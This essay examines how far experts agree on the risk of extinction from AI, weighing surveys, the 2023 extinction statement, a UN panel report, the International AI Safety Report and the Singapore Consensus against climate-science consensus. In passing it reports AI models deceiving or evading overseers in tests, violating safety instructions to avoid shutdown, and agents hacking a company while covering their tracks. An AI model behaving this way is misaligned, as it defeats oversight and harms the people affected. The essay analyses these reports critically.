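After the talk, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though that group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Nearly everyone already agreed with the sentence before the talk, so overall agreement could hardly rise, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

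None of these polls sampled AI researchers, so they don't show how many researchers would agree with the statement that hundreds of their colleagues signed. The closest evidence is the AI Impacts survey, in which 70 percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did at the time. This claim is weaker than the statement. The survey defined AI safety research to include work on any risk from AI, so someone worried only about biased hiring software could agree.

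### Size, date and rank

Most researchers who answered these surveys think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is more than negligible, but their agreement falls short of a consensus. Fewer than four in five supported even Field's loosely worded statement about concern, whereas nearly all the climate experts in Doran's second survey accepted a much more specific claim about the cause of the warming. The AI surveys also had response rates between 4 and 15 percent, so the views of most people invited are unknown.

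Agreement is much weaker on how large the risk is. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 36 percent thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". About 5 percent of the researchers it targeted took part. In another study that year, the median estimate of the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The question did not mention disempowerment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports individual estimates from September 2026 as high as 70 percent within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down.

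Agreement is easier to reach on smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent probability to a major harmful event caused by AI by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 percent. They thought the most likely forms were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people can differ by decades depending on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two events are nearly identical, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. For tasks, the 50 percent point was 17 years away when researchers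 gave a year for a fixed probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a fixed year.

Researchers also disagree on how the risk ranks against other problems. This disagreement is most relevant to the phrase "global priority". AI Impacts asked some participants about Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of these participants, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. As a group, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

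They also disagreed on whether to slow down. Asked in 2023 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 39 percent chose faster. Opinion may have shifted since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which researchers who favoured slowing the development of the most advanced AI and those who favoured stopping it together made up more than half of the AI researchers questioned.

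Measuring a change in opinion would require asking a similar sample the 2023 questions again. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 with nearly the same questions, and said in late 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

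## What the international scientific panels on AI assert

The science academies and the IPCC gathered experts to write down what the evidence showed, rather than polling climate scientists. Experts have begun to produce similar assessments of AI. Three appeared in 2026: the International AI Safety Report in February, then in July the preliminary report of a United Nations panel and a set of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, chaired the February report, co-chairs the UN panel, and sat on the steering committee in Singapore.

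### Loss of control in the February report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. In the second edition, from 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts take seriously the possibility that losing control of AI could lead to "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Like Jacob Coxon's claim about AI developers, this is a claim about what people believe, and it leaves open how many experts hold this view and how likely they think such outcomes are.

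The next finding is that "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. People with very different estimates can accept this finding, just as they could sign the extinction statement, but only the finding mentions their disagreement. A survey could refute the finding by showing that nearly all experts give similar estimates.

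Bengio and colleagues also explain what the experts disagree about. Three things would have to come together for people to lose control: AI systems capable of undermining control, a tendency in those systems to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The risk therefore can't be higher than the chance that all three are present:

P(loss of control) ≤ P(capability) × P(tendency, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

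Suppose one expert puts capability at 80 percent, tendency at 50 percent and opportunity at 50 percent, and another puts them at 40, 10 and 25 percent. Multiplying the factors gives upper limits of 20 percent and 1 percent. The experts differ most on tendency, by a factor of five compared with two for each of the others, so they should start by comparing their evidence on tendency. The extinction statement lists no steps, so two signatories who also differ by a factor of 20 have no such starting point.

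The IPCC defines words such as "likely" by ranges of probability, but Bengio and colleagues give neither a percentage nor a term defined this way for loss of control. They call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous".

About present systems they commit themselves to much more. They found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". In laboratory tests, some models had deceived or evaded their overseers. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers. The report also gives a rate of progress. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that is roughly a tripling, the length of the tasks doubled about every seven and a half months:

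12 / log₂ 3 ≈ 7.6

This fits the seven-month average since 2019 that they give elsewhere. By July the UN panel was citing a study that put the doubling time at four to seven months.

The February report uses evidence published before December 2025, so its claims about current systems may be out of date. On 21 September 2026, the UN panel issued a brief on an incident that July in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) describes how the agents, which had a seemingly harmless task, set themselves dangerous sub-goals and tried to cover their tracks. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described such behaviour as rudimentary and observed in laboratory settings. The incident weakens that description, but it doesn't by itself refute their judgement that current systems can't cause loss of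 control, because they define this as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

### What the UN panel found lacking

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed 40 experts to it. Their preliminary report (2026) covers AI in medicine, farming, schools and elections, and devotes only a few passages to keeping control of AI systems. In the summary, the panel writes that "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating.

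The sentence about guarantees rules out very little. People can accept it whether they expect an agent to disobey once in a million tasks or once in ten, and hardly any complex technology comes with a scientific guarantee. The sentence about actual violations is more informative because it asserts that they already happen. The panel gives the example of AI systems that have violated their safety instructions in laboratory settings in order to avoid being shut down. Other researchers can repeat such tests.

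The panel is less consistent about methods of control. In the body of the report, it writes that reliable methods "remain underdeveloped", which suggests that some exist in an early form, whereas "lacking" suggests that there are none. The only source it cites for the sentence in the body is a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose authors include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. That paper can show that the problem was open in 2015, but not that it is still unsolved. The claim is probably right, though. Elsewhere the panel lists several specific weaknesses, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, and calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.

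The panel also writes that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. It gives no starting level, so the phrase would also fit a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The report does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it makes no finding on whether AI might drive humanity extinct. The nearest passage is a warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The first example is novices using AI maliciously, in areas from fraud to biotechnology. The omission of extinction is not a rejection of the risk, just as climate papers that took no position on the cause of the warming were not rejecting a human cause. The panel did not aim to cover every risk, its members had about three months to produce the report, and its mandate excludes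 military uses of AI.

Other passages are specific enough for a reader to check and correct. The panel describes a "1,000% surge" in the number of security flaws that developers found each month in the Firefox browser with the help of advanced models. It reports 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. That is a rise of 1,310 to 2,015 percent, so the panel understated the increase.

The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but it sometimes recommends policy. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an agent. A reader can accept the panel's findings about agents and still reject this advice.

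### Who agreed to what

According to a disclaimer at the front of the UN report, the text represents "a broad consensus" among the panel's members, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral".

A disclaimer like this lets 40 people from different disciplines and countries publish a long report within months, but nobody can tell how many of them support any particular sentence. If the report contained 100 findings, and half of the members rejected the first ten while the other half rejected the next ten, every member would accept 90 findings. That is surely broad agreement, yet 20 of the findings would have the support of only half the panel. The panel may well agree strongly on the sentence about missing control methods, but given the disclaimer, that sentence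 could also be like one of those 20.

The February report carries even less formal commitment. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an advisory panel, but those members gave "technical feedback only". Neither AI report went through anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments.

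The report attributes one belief to all contributors, that "constructive and transparent scientific discourse on AI is necessary" for people to gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Hardly anyone would deny this. The range of views among the senior advisers is more impressive. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a reply rejecting it, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer a survey he thought reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. The advisers did not have to endorse the report, but they had a chance to object to its wording.

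The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence because some of the same people worked on them. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the February report and sit on the UN panel. The panel repeatedly cites the February report, and several of that report's writers also helped write the Singapore document.

### Agreement on what to study

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement. They describe the text as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document".

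Like the 2023 signatories, they agreed on a prescriptive claim, but they were far more specific about what to do. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and safeguards that people can't easily remove from openly released models. They also want filters that keep images of child abuse out of training data, and screening of commercial DNA orders.

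Hendrycks had avoided a long list of interventions in 2023 because he feared it would divide the signatories. A list of research topics is less divisive, since a person can support research on a danger without believing the danger is real. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely may want better tests because they expect reassuring results. Companies also have less to fear from research than from a ban. The contributors write that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what they learn comes at "little to no competitive cost", which helps explain why employees of rival companies took part.

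The contributors report "a high level of expert agreement" in their summary but give no figure. People who attend a meeting on AI safety are also more likely than other AI researchers to think the subject deserves priority. The document is therefore good evidence of what AI safety specialists want to work on, but weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general would choose.

The contributors do make some factual claims. They write that AI behaviour that undermines control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, part of the problem is that developers don't use the methods they have, which more research won't fix. The contributors accept this and call for stronger incentives and accountability, so their text is closer to policy than its own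 description suggests.

### Six claims and six questions

The table puts the six questions to two claims from each text.

| Claim | What happens? | How likely is it? | By when? | Through what cause? | On what evidence? | What finding would show it false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: current systems can't cause loss of control | AI systems stay within people's control | Stated as fact | Evidence to late 2025 | Agents lack the necessary capabilities | Tests of models | A system of that time that nobody could bring back under control |
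| The same: experts differ greatly on the likelihood | Experts disagree | No figure for the risk | At present | Different views of capabilities, behaviour and deployment | Published work on both sides | A survey with nearly uniform answers |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: reliable control methods are lacking | Developers can't be sure of keeping control | Stated as fact | July 2026 | Oversight lags behind capabilities | One 2015 paper and a list of weaknesses | A method that reliably works |
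| The same: agents already violate instructions | Agents disobey | Stated as fact, with no rate | Already | Not stated in general | Laboratory tests and reported cases | Errors in the tests and reports |
| Singapore Consensus: AI behaviour undermines safety tests | Tests become unreliable | Stated as fact | "Now" | For instance, models recognise tests | Developments over the past year | Equal results whether or not models recognise the test |
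| The same: many recent incidents were preventable | Avoidable incidents occur | "Many", with no share | Recent | Developers don't adopt good practice | None in the summary | A review showing that existing methods would have failed |

The 2023 extinction statement gave no evidence, no date and no test that could show it to be false. Most of the panels' claims offer more evidence, are clearer about timing and are easier to test, because they describe systems and safeguards that already exist. None of them gives the probability of a future catastrophe, so the panels are more precise about present AI than about the extinction risk that the signatories raised.

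These claims also do not settle whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone can accept that control methods are lacking and still think AI systems will never become powerful enough for this to cause extinction. But the claims do remove some reasons for confidence, such as the belief that developers already know how to keep very capable agents under control.

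### Bengio in his own name

In the United Nations (2026) press release for the launch of the UN panel's report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. His wording is more alarming than the report's, but he claims hardly more, since the panel had already written that catastrophic outcomes may follow. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, went further and called the risks "to our species" too high. The panel had not referred to the survival of the species in those terms, and whether a risk is too high is a judgement about values.

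The co-chairs also wrote in a joint message that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks" on a large scale, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not on the panel, told governments "Do not wait" in remarks that the United Nations (2026) published.

By September Bengio was speaking more strongly. He told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that the technology needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he spoke of "an unprecedented threat" and said that AI companies admit the catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions".

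In February, by contrast, Bengio and his colleagues had written that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". The two statements conflict less than they seem to. "Losing control" describes a process that may still be reversible, whereas the February report was about a loss of control that would be very hard or impossible to reverse. Hugging Face was also hacked between the two statements. In addition, the February text carries a disclaimer that it does not represent Bengio's personal opinion.

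In 2005 the president of the Royal Society attached his own criticism of American policy to the academies' joint statement, and his American counterpart could point to the agreed text in reply. Members of the UN panel who are less worried than Bengio can likewise point to their panel's agreed text. On 22 September, the day before Bengio's speech to the Security Council, AFP reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. Deccan Chronicle ran the story as *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

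## Whether thin wording trades content for agreement

The UN's AI experts agreed on a joint report without giving the probability of a catastrophe. The signatories of the extinction statement agreed on a recommendation without giving a probability, date or mechanism. Governments left a similar gap when they drafted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. In Article 2, they set the aim of holding greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*), but they did not say what level would be dangerous. According to the IPCC, 189 countries had ratified the convention by December 2006.

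The table compares this aim with later claims about climate change and AI.

| Text | What its backers accept | What they can still dispute | Known agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, Article 2 (1992) | Governments should keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level | Where that level lies | 189 countries by December 2006 |
| IPCC (1995) | People have a discernible influence on the climate | How large it is | Government delegates approved it |
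| Science academies (2005) | People probably caused most of the recent warming, and nations should act promptly | How far to cut emissions, and at what cost | Eleven academies |
| Doran's second survey (2019) | The warming is mostly due to human activity | How far above half the human share is | 151 of 153 climate experts |
| IPCC (2021) | People warmed the surface by about 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C | How much each human cause contributed | Governments approved it line by line |
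| Extinction statement (2023) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Probability, date, mechanism and remedy | Over 350 signatories at launch; about 40 to 96% in polls of other groups |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists and the public support it | Which harm to expect, and who counts as an expert | Over 50,000 signatures |
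| UN panel on AI (2026) | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking | Whether people will lose control | "Broad" agreement among 40 members |

Survey results suggest that thin wording isn't enough to produce agreement. Nearly all the climate experts in Doran's survey accepted the detailed claim that global warming is mostly human-caused, while only about 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates polled in 2024 agreed with the thinner extinction statement. The comparison is rough, because none of these polls measured AI researchers' agreement with the extinction statement. The result is consistent with the entailment rule, which can't rank claims about different subjects. People may have much better evidence for a detailed claim on one subject than for a thin claim on another.

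### What a signature is evidence of

A smoke alarm that rings all day, whether or not there is a fire, gives no warning of one. Similarly, a signature is evidence for a claim only if the signer would have been more likely to refuse had the claim been false. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it provides:

odds after signing = odds before × P(signs, if the claim is true) / P(signs, if the claim is false)

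Suppose a reader thinks two claims are each as likely to be true as false. Ninety-five percent of experts would sign the first claim whether or not it is true, so a signature leaves the reader's estimate at 50 percent. Eighty percent of experts would sign the second claim if it were true, but only 20 percent would if it were false. A signature is therefore four times as likely if the second claim is true, and one signature raises the reader's estimate from 50 to 80 percent. An organiser who asked 1,000 experts would collect about 950 signatures for the first claim and at most about 800 for the second, but the 950 signatures would be no evidence that the first claim is true.

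If the experts judge independently, each further signature on the second claim multiplies the odds by four. Three signatures bring the odds to 64 to 1, or more than 98 percent. But each refusal divides the odds by four, so five signatures and five refusals cancel out. The published list for the extinction statement has no count of refusals, so readers can't do this calculation.

Signatures also add less when people copy each other. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller uses Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The group's agreement deserves no more trust than the guru's opinion alone. Some people whom Dan Hendrycks approached for the extinction statement were waiting for their friends to sign first. If someone would sign whatever seven friends had signed, the ratio for their signature is 1, however precise the text is.

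Whether the extinction statement resembles the first claim or the second depends on what a reader wants to learn from it. Many people decline to agree with it, so agreement is good evidence that a person takes the risk seriously, but it can be very weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or more before the talk, and 93 percent agreed with the statement. Even if everyone who didn't agree had a lower estimate, about 84 percent of the lower group still agreed. The ratio of the higher group's agreement rate to the lower group's is then at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2. Learning that someone in the audience agreed would raise the probability that they were in the higher group from 57 percent to at most 61 percent. Agreement may separate high estimates from low ones better in a more divided group.

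### Agreement that hides disagreement

In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher of biology John Beatty, examines how they worked. The group had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. It weighed the value of a consensus against the value of reporting its members' disagreement accurately, and chose consensus. According to Miller's summary, the report masked major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists worried that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if geneticists seemed divided, and they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. A blog post on the paper, *Masking Expert Disagreement*, quotes Beatty's comparison with parents who set aside their differences about child-rearing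 and give their children a single piece of advice.

The geneticists presented detailed advice as if they agreed on it more than they did. Hendrycks, by contrast, said openly that he had kept the text short to unite people who disagreed. Thin wording can be an honest alternative to masking disagreement, since drafters who state only what everybody accepts don't have to pretend to agree on the rest. But citing the list of names later as proof that the signatories agree on the danger hides their disagreement.

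Beatty's worry applies more directly to the climate academies, which issue detailed texts under a single name. The president of the Russian academy signed the 2005 statement before the academy's own climate council had discussed it, and readers could not have known that the council would object. The IPCC reduces the problem by attaching a likelihood to its claims and publishing ranges, so readers can see how much remains uncertain.

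People can agree for many reasons other than knowing the answer. For about thirty years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and Miller gives several reasons this mistake lasted. A prominent researcher had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure. In 1984 the scientist Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to help overturn the consensus.

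Miller proposes that outsiders should infer a claim's truth from experts' agreement only when knowledge best explains that agreement. He gives three conditions that make this likely, and a group can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is that the experts mean the same thing and share standards of evidence. At a UN population conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates agreed on a document while leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. Miller doesn't count such an agreement as a sign of knowledge. But he allows experts to disagree about deeper questions. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, and Miller would limit their consensus to the mathematics. The mathematics still yields exact predictions, so a claim can leave out a dispute without being thin.

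The second condition is that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. The third is that the experts are socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus, backed by several kinds of studies, that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. That consensus would lose its force if tobacco companies turned out to have paid for all the studies.

Climate scientists largely meet these conditions on the human share of the warming. They work with the same temperature records and statistical methods, and evidence from the oceans, the stratosphere and the Sun supports the same cause. The academies that signed in 2005 came from countries with very different interests, including oil exporters. Climate scientists are most open to criticism on the second condition, because much of the analysis depends on similar climate models.

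The signatories of the extinction statement do best on diversity. The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, legal scholars, nuclear scientists, climate scientists, professors at Chinese universities and company executives among them. But they had no common account of what "from AI" meant, and no shared method for estimating the risk. They also had different dangers in mind, so their agreement did not combine several lines of evidence for one claim. A biologist's expectation that someone will use AI to make a pathogen doesn't support the claim that machines will seize power. Evidence for both dangers would raise the estimated overall risk of extinction from AI, but each danger would need its own evidence.

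The UN panel's claim about control methods falls between these cases. "Reliable" is somewhat open to interpretation, but researchers can repeat many of the laboratory tests, and the panel's members come from many countries and disciplines. None of this settles whether AI will cause extinction. A claim can fail all of Miller's conditions and still be true, but readers then need the arguments for it because they can't rely on the agreement.

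### Agreeing on what to do

People often have to act together before they agree on why. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a course of action but not on the theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will one day yield a medicine. If they insisted on a common reason first, they might end up with no law.

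Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement support a single policy. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists reasons for that policy ranging from economic upheaval to extinction.

Sunstein's idea fits the extinction statement less well, because its signatories didn't settle on a course of action. He used another term, incompletely specified agreements, for cases in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for instance, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. The signatories disagreed about both the reasons and the measures. Sunstein's argument is a good defence for leaving out the mechanism, but a weaker one for leaving out remedies, since a government can't carry out "a global priority" until somebody says what to do. General principles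 can still be useful early on, and many constitutions begin with them.

The organisers also wanted to create common knowledge that many experts take severe AI risks seriously, which didn't require any new evidence about AI. DW quotes their hope that the statement would "open up discussion", and it makes sense to judge the statement by whether it did. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded in less than two weeks. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he proposed a set of initiatives on the global governance of AI and presented them as an answer to the experts' warnings. After that, researchers who worried about extinction had little reason to think that they were alone, or that nobody in politics had heard of the idea.

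The statement's effect is hard to isolate because Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google over his fears about AI also drew wide attention that month. A better test would have been to ask AI researchers, before and after the launch, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried. Some of what the public learned was also wrong. Guterres said that experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war", but that comparison was in the headline of the press release, not in the statement.

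### A closer match from 1992

Comparing a warning about extinction with a claim about past warming is somewhat unfair. Scientists have measured the warming and can look for its cause in the record. Extinction would be a single future event, and its probability depends on what people decide to do, including how they respond to the warning. If governments acted on the warning and no extinction followed, some people would say the precautions had worked and others would say they had been unnecessary. AI researchers in 2023 could not have produced a figure equivalent to the IPCC's 1.07 °C.

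This explains why the signatories wrote so little, but it doesn't add anything to what they wrote. A doctor who can't yet diagnose a patient can reasonably say only that the symptoms need investigating. Her colleagues may all agree with her without agreeing on a diagnosis.

Article 2 of the climate convention is a fairer comparison because it, too, is an aim that people adopted before they could specify the danger. Governments agreed to it three years before the IPCC found a "discernible" human influence on the climate. They gave no number for "dangerous" and no deadline in years, asking only that greenhouse gases stabilise soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. Governments that disagreed by several degrees about how much warming was tolerable could still ratify the same article.

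The UNFCCC nevertheless makes more factual claims than the extinction statement does. Its preamble states that human activities have been substantially increasing the concentrations of greenhouse gases and that this "will result on average in an additional warming", a prediction that could have proved false. The preamble is more cautious about the harm, stating that the warming "may adversely affect" ecosystems and people, and it acknowledges "many uncertainties" about its timing, size and regional patterns. The convention also names the quantity that governments would have to control. By contrast, anyone carrying out the extinction statement's recommendation has to decide whether to limit computing power, weapons research or something else.

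Governments could add detail later because the aim included a named quantity. They agreed in 1992 to avoid danger, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they set the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. A thin aim can therefore lead to a more exact one, but agreeing on an aim does not guarantee progress towards it, since human-caused warming is still increasing.

Governments ratify treaties for many reasons, including aid, trade and good relations with their neighbours, so 189 ratifications are poor evidence about the atmosphere. People who want to show that humans caused warming can cite the IPCC and the research behind it instead. AI had no comparable assessment in 2023, and people began to use the extinction statement both as a call for action and as evidence about the danger.

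### From signatures to "consensus"

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, described the signatories in its press release as a coalition "establishing" the risk of extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A coalition can declare this, but it would need evidence to establish it.

Fisher and Severini object that Guterres "glossed over several deep divisions" by presenting the statement as the uniform assessment of experts. Experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks, would be good or bad for humanity, and about whether AI is going to transform society at all. The criticism of Guterres is fair, but Fisher and Severini make a smaller mistake of the same kind when they describe the signatories as people who fear AGI as an existential threat. Bruce Schneier signed even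 though he did not think AI could cause human extinction.

The campaign group ControlAI has paraphrased the 2023 statement in at least three ways. In its *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British lawmakers support, ControlAI accurately reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have stated that mitigating the risk "should be a global priority". In *Sign our open statement*, addressed to the public, it writes that they "have warned that AI threatens human extinction", which turns a recommendation into a factual claim. Some signatories have given that warning elsewhere, but they didn't do so by signing. In *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, ControlAI goes further and puts the risk "on par with nuclear war", but the 2023 sentence appears directly below, so a careful reader can see the difference.

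*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. The four researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) are "a significant threat that should be addressed". In the next sentence, they cite the hundreds of signatures on the extinction statement.

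The signatures on the extinction statement don't establish the consensus that Scher and colleagues describe, because the signatories were never a sample of the field and the statement doesn't mention misaligned AI. A signatory who worried only about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen would not be part of that consensus.

Their formal reference for the consensus is a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The University of Oxford (2024) said it was the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments regarding the risks of advanced AI. The priorities, which include better-funded oversight institutions and stricter risk assessments, are more specific than the extinction statement, and the authors include leading figures from several countries. But co-authors can be expected to agree with their own article,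 and their agreement doesn't show how many other researchers agree.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which is better suited to the question. In it, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 62 percent gave it a lower one. The statement at the start of their paper that "Experts differ in their assessment of the situation" describes these results better than "broad consensus" does. A weaker claim, that many AI researchers think the risk is large enough to deserve more attention, would have been easy to defend.

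Their case for a treaty doesn't depend on a consensus. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that other industries take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. They add that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful systems. This would be what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, since its supporters would not need to agree on how likely extinction is.

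*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, draws a more modest conclusion from the same signatures. It notes that many of the experts who signed are independent of industry, and concludes that their warnings "should be taken seriously". The signatures support this. Hundreds of informed people, many with nothing to gain from publicity for AI companies, signed a public call for work on the risk of extinction. That is a good reason to examine their arguments and to ask other researchers what they think. The signatures don't establish how many researchers would agree, how probable extinction is, or whether it would come from a machine or from a person using one.
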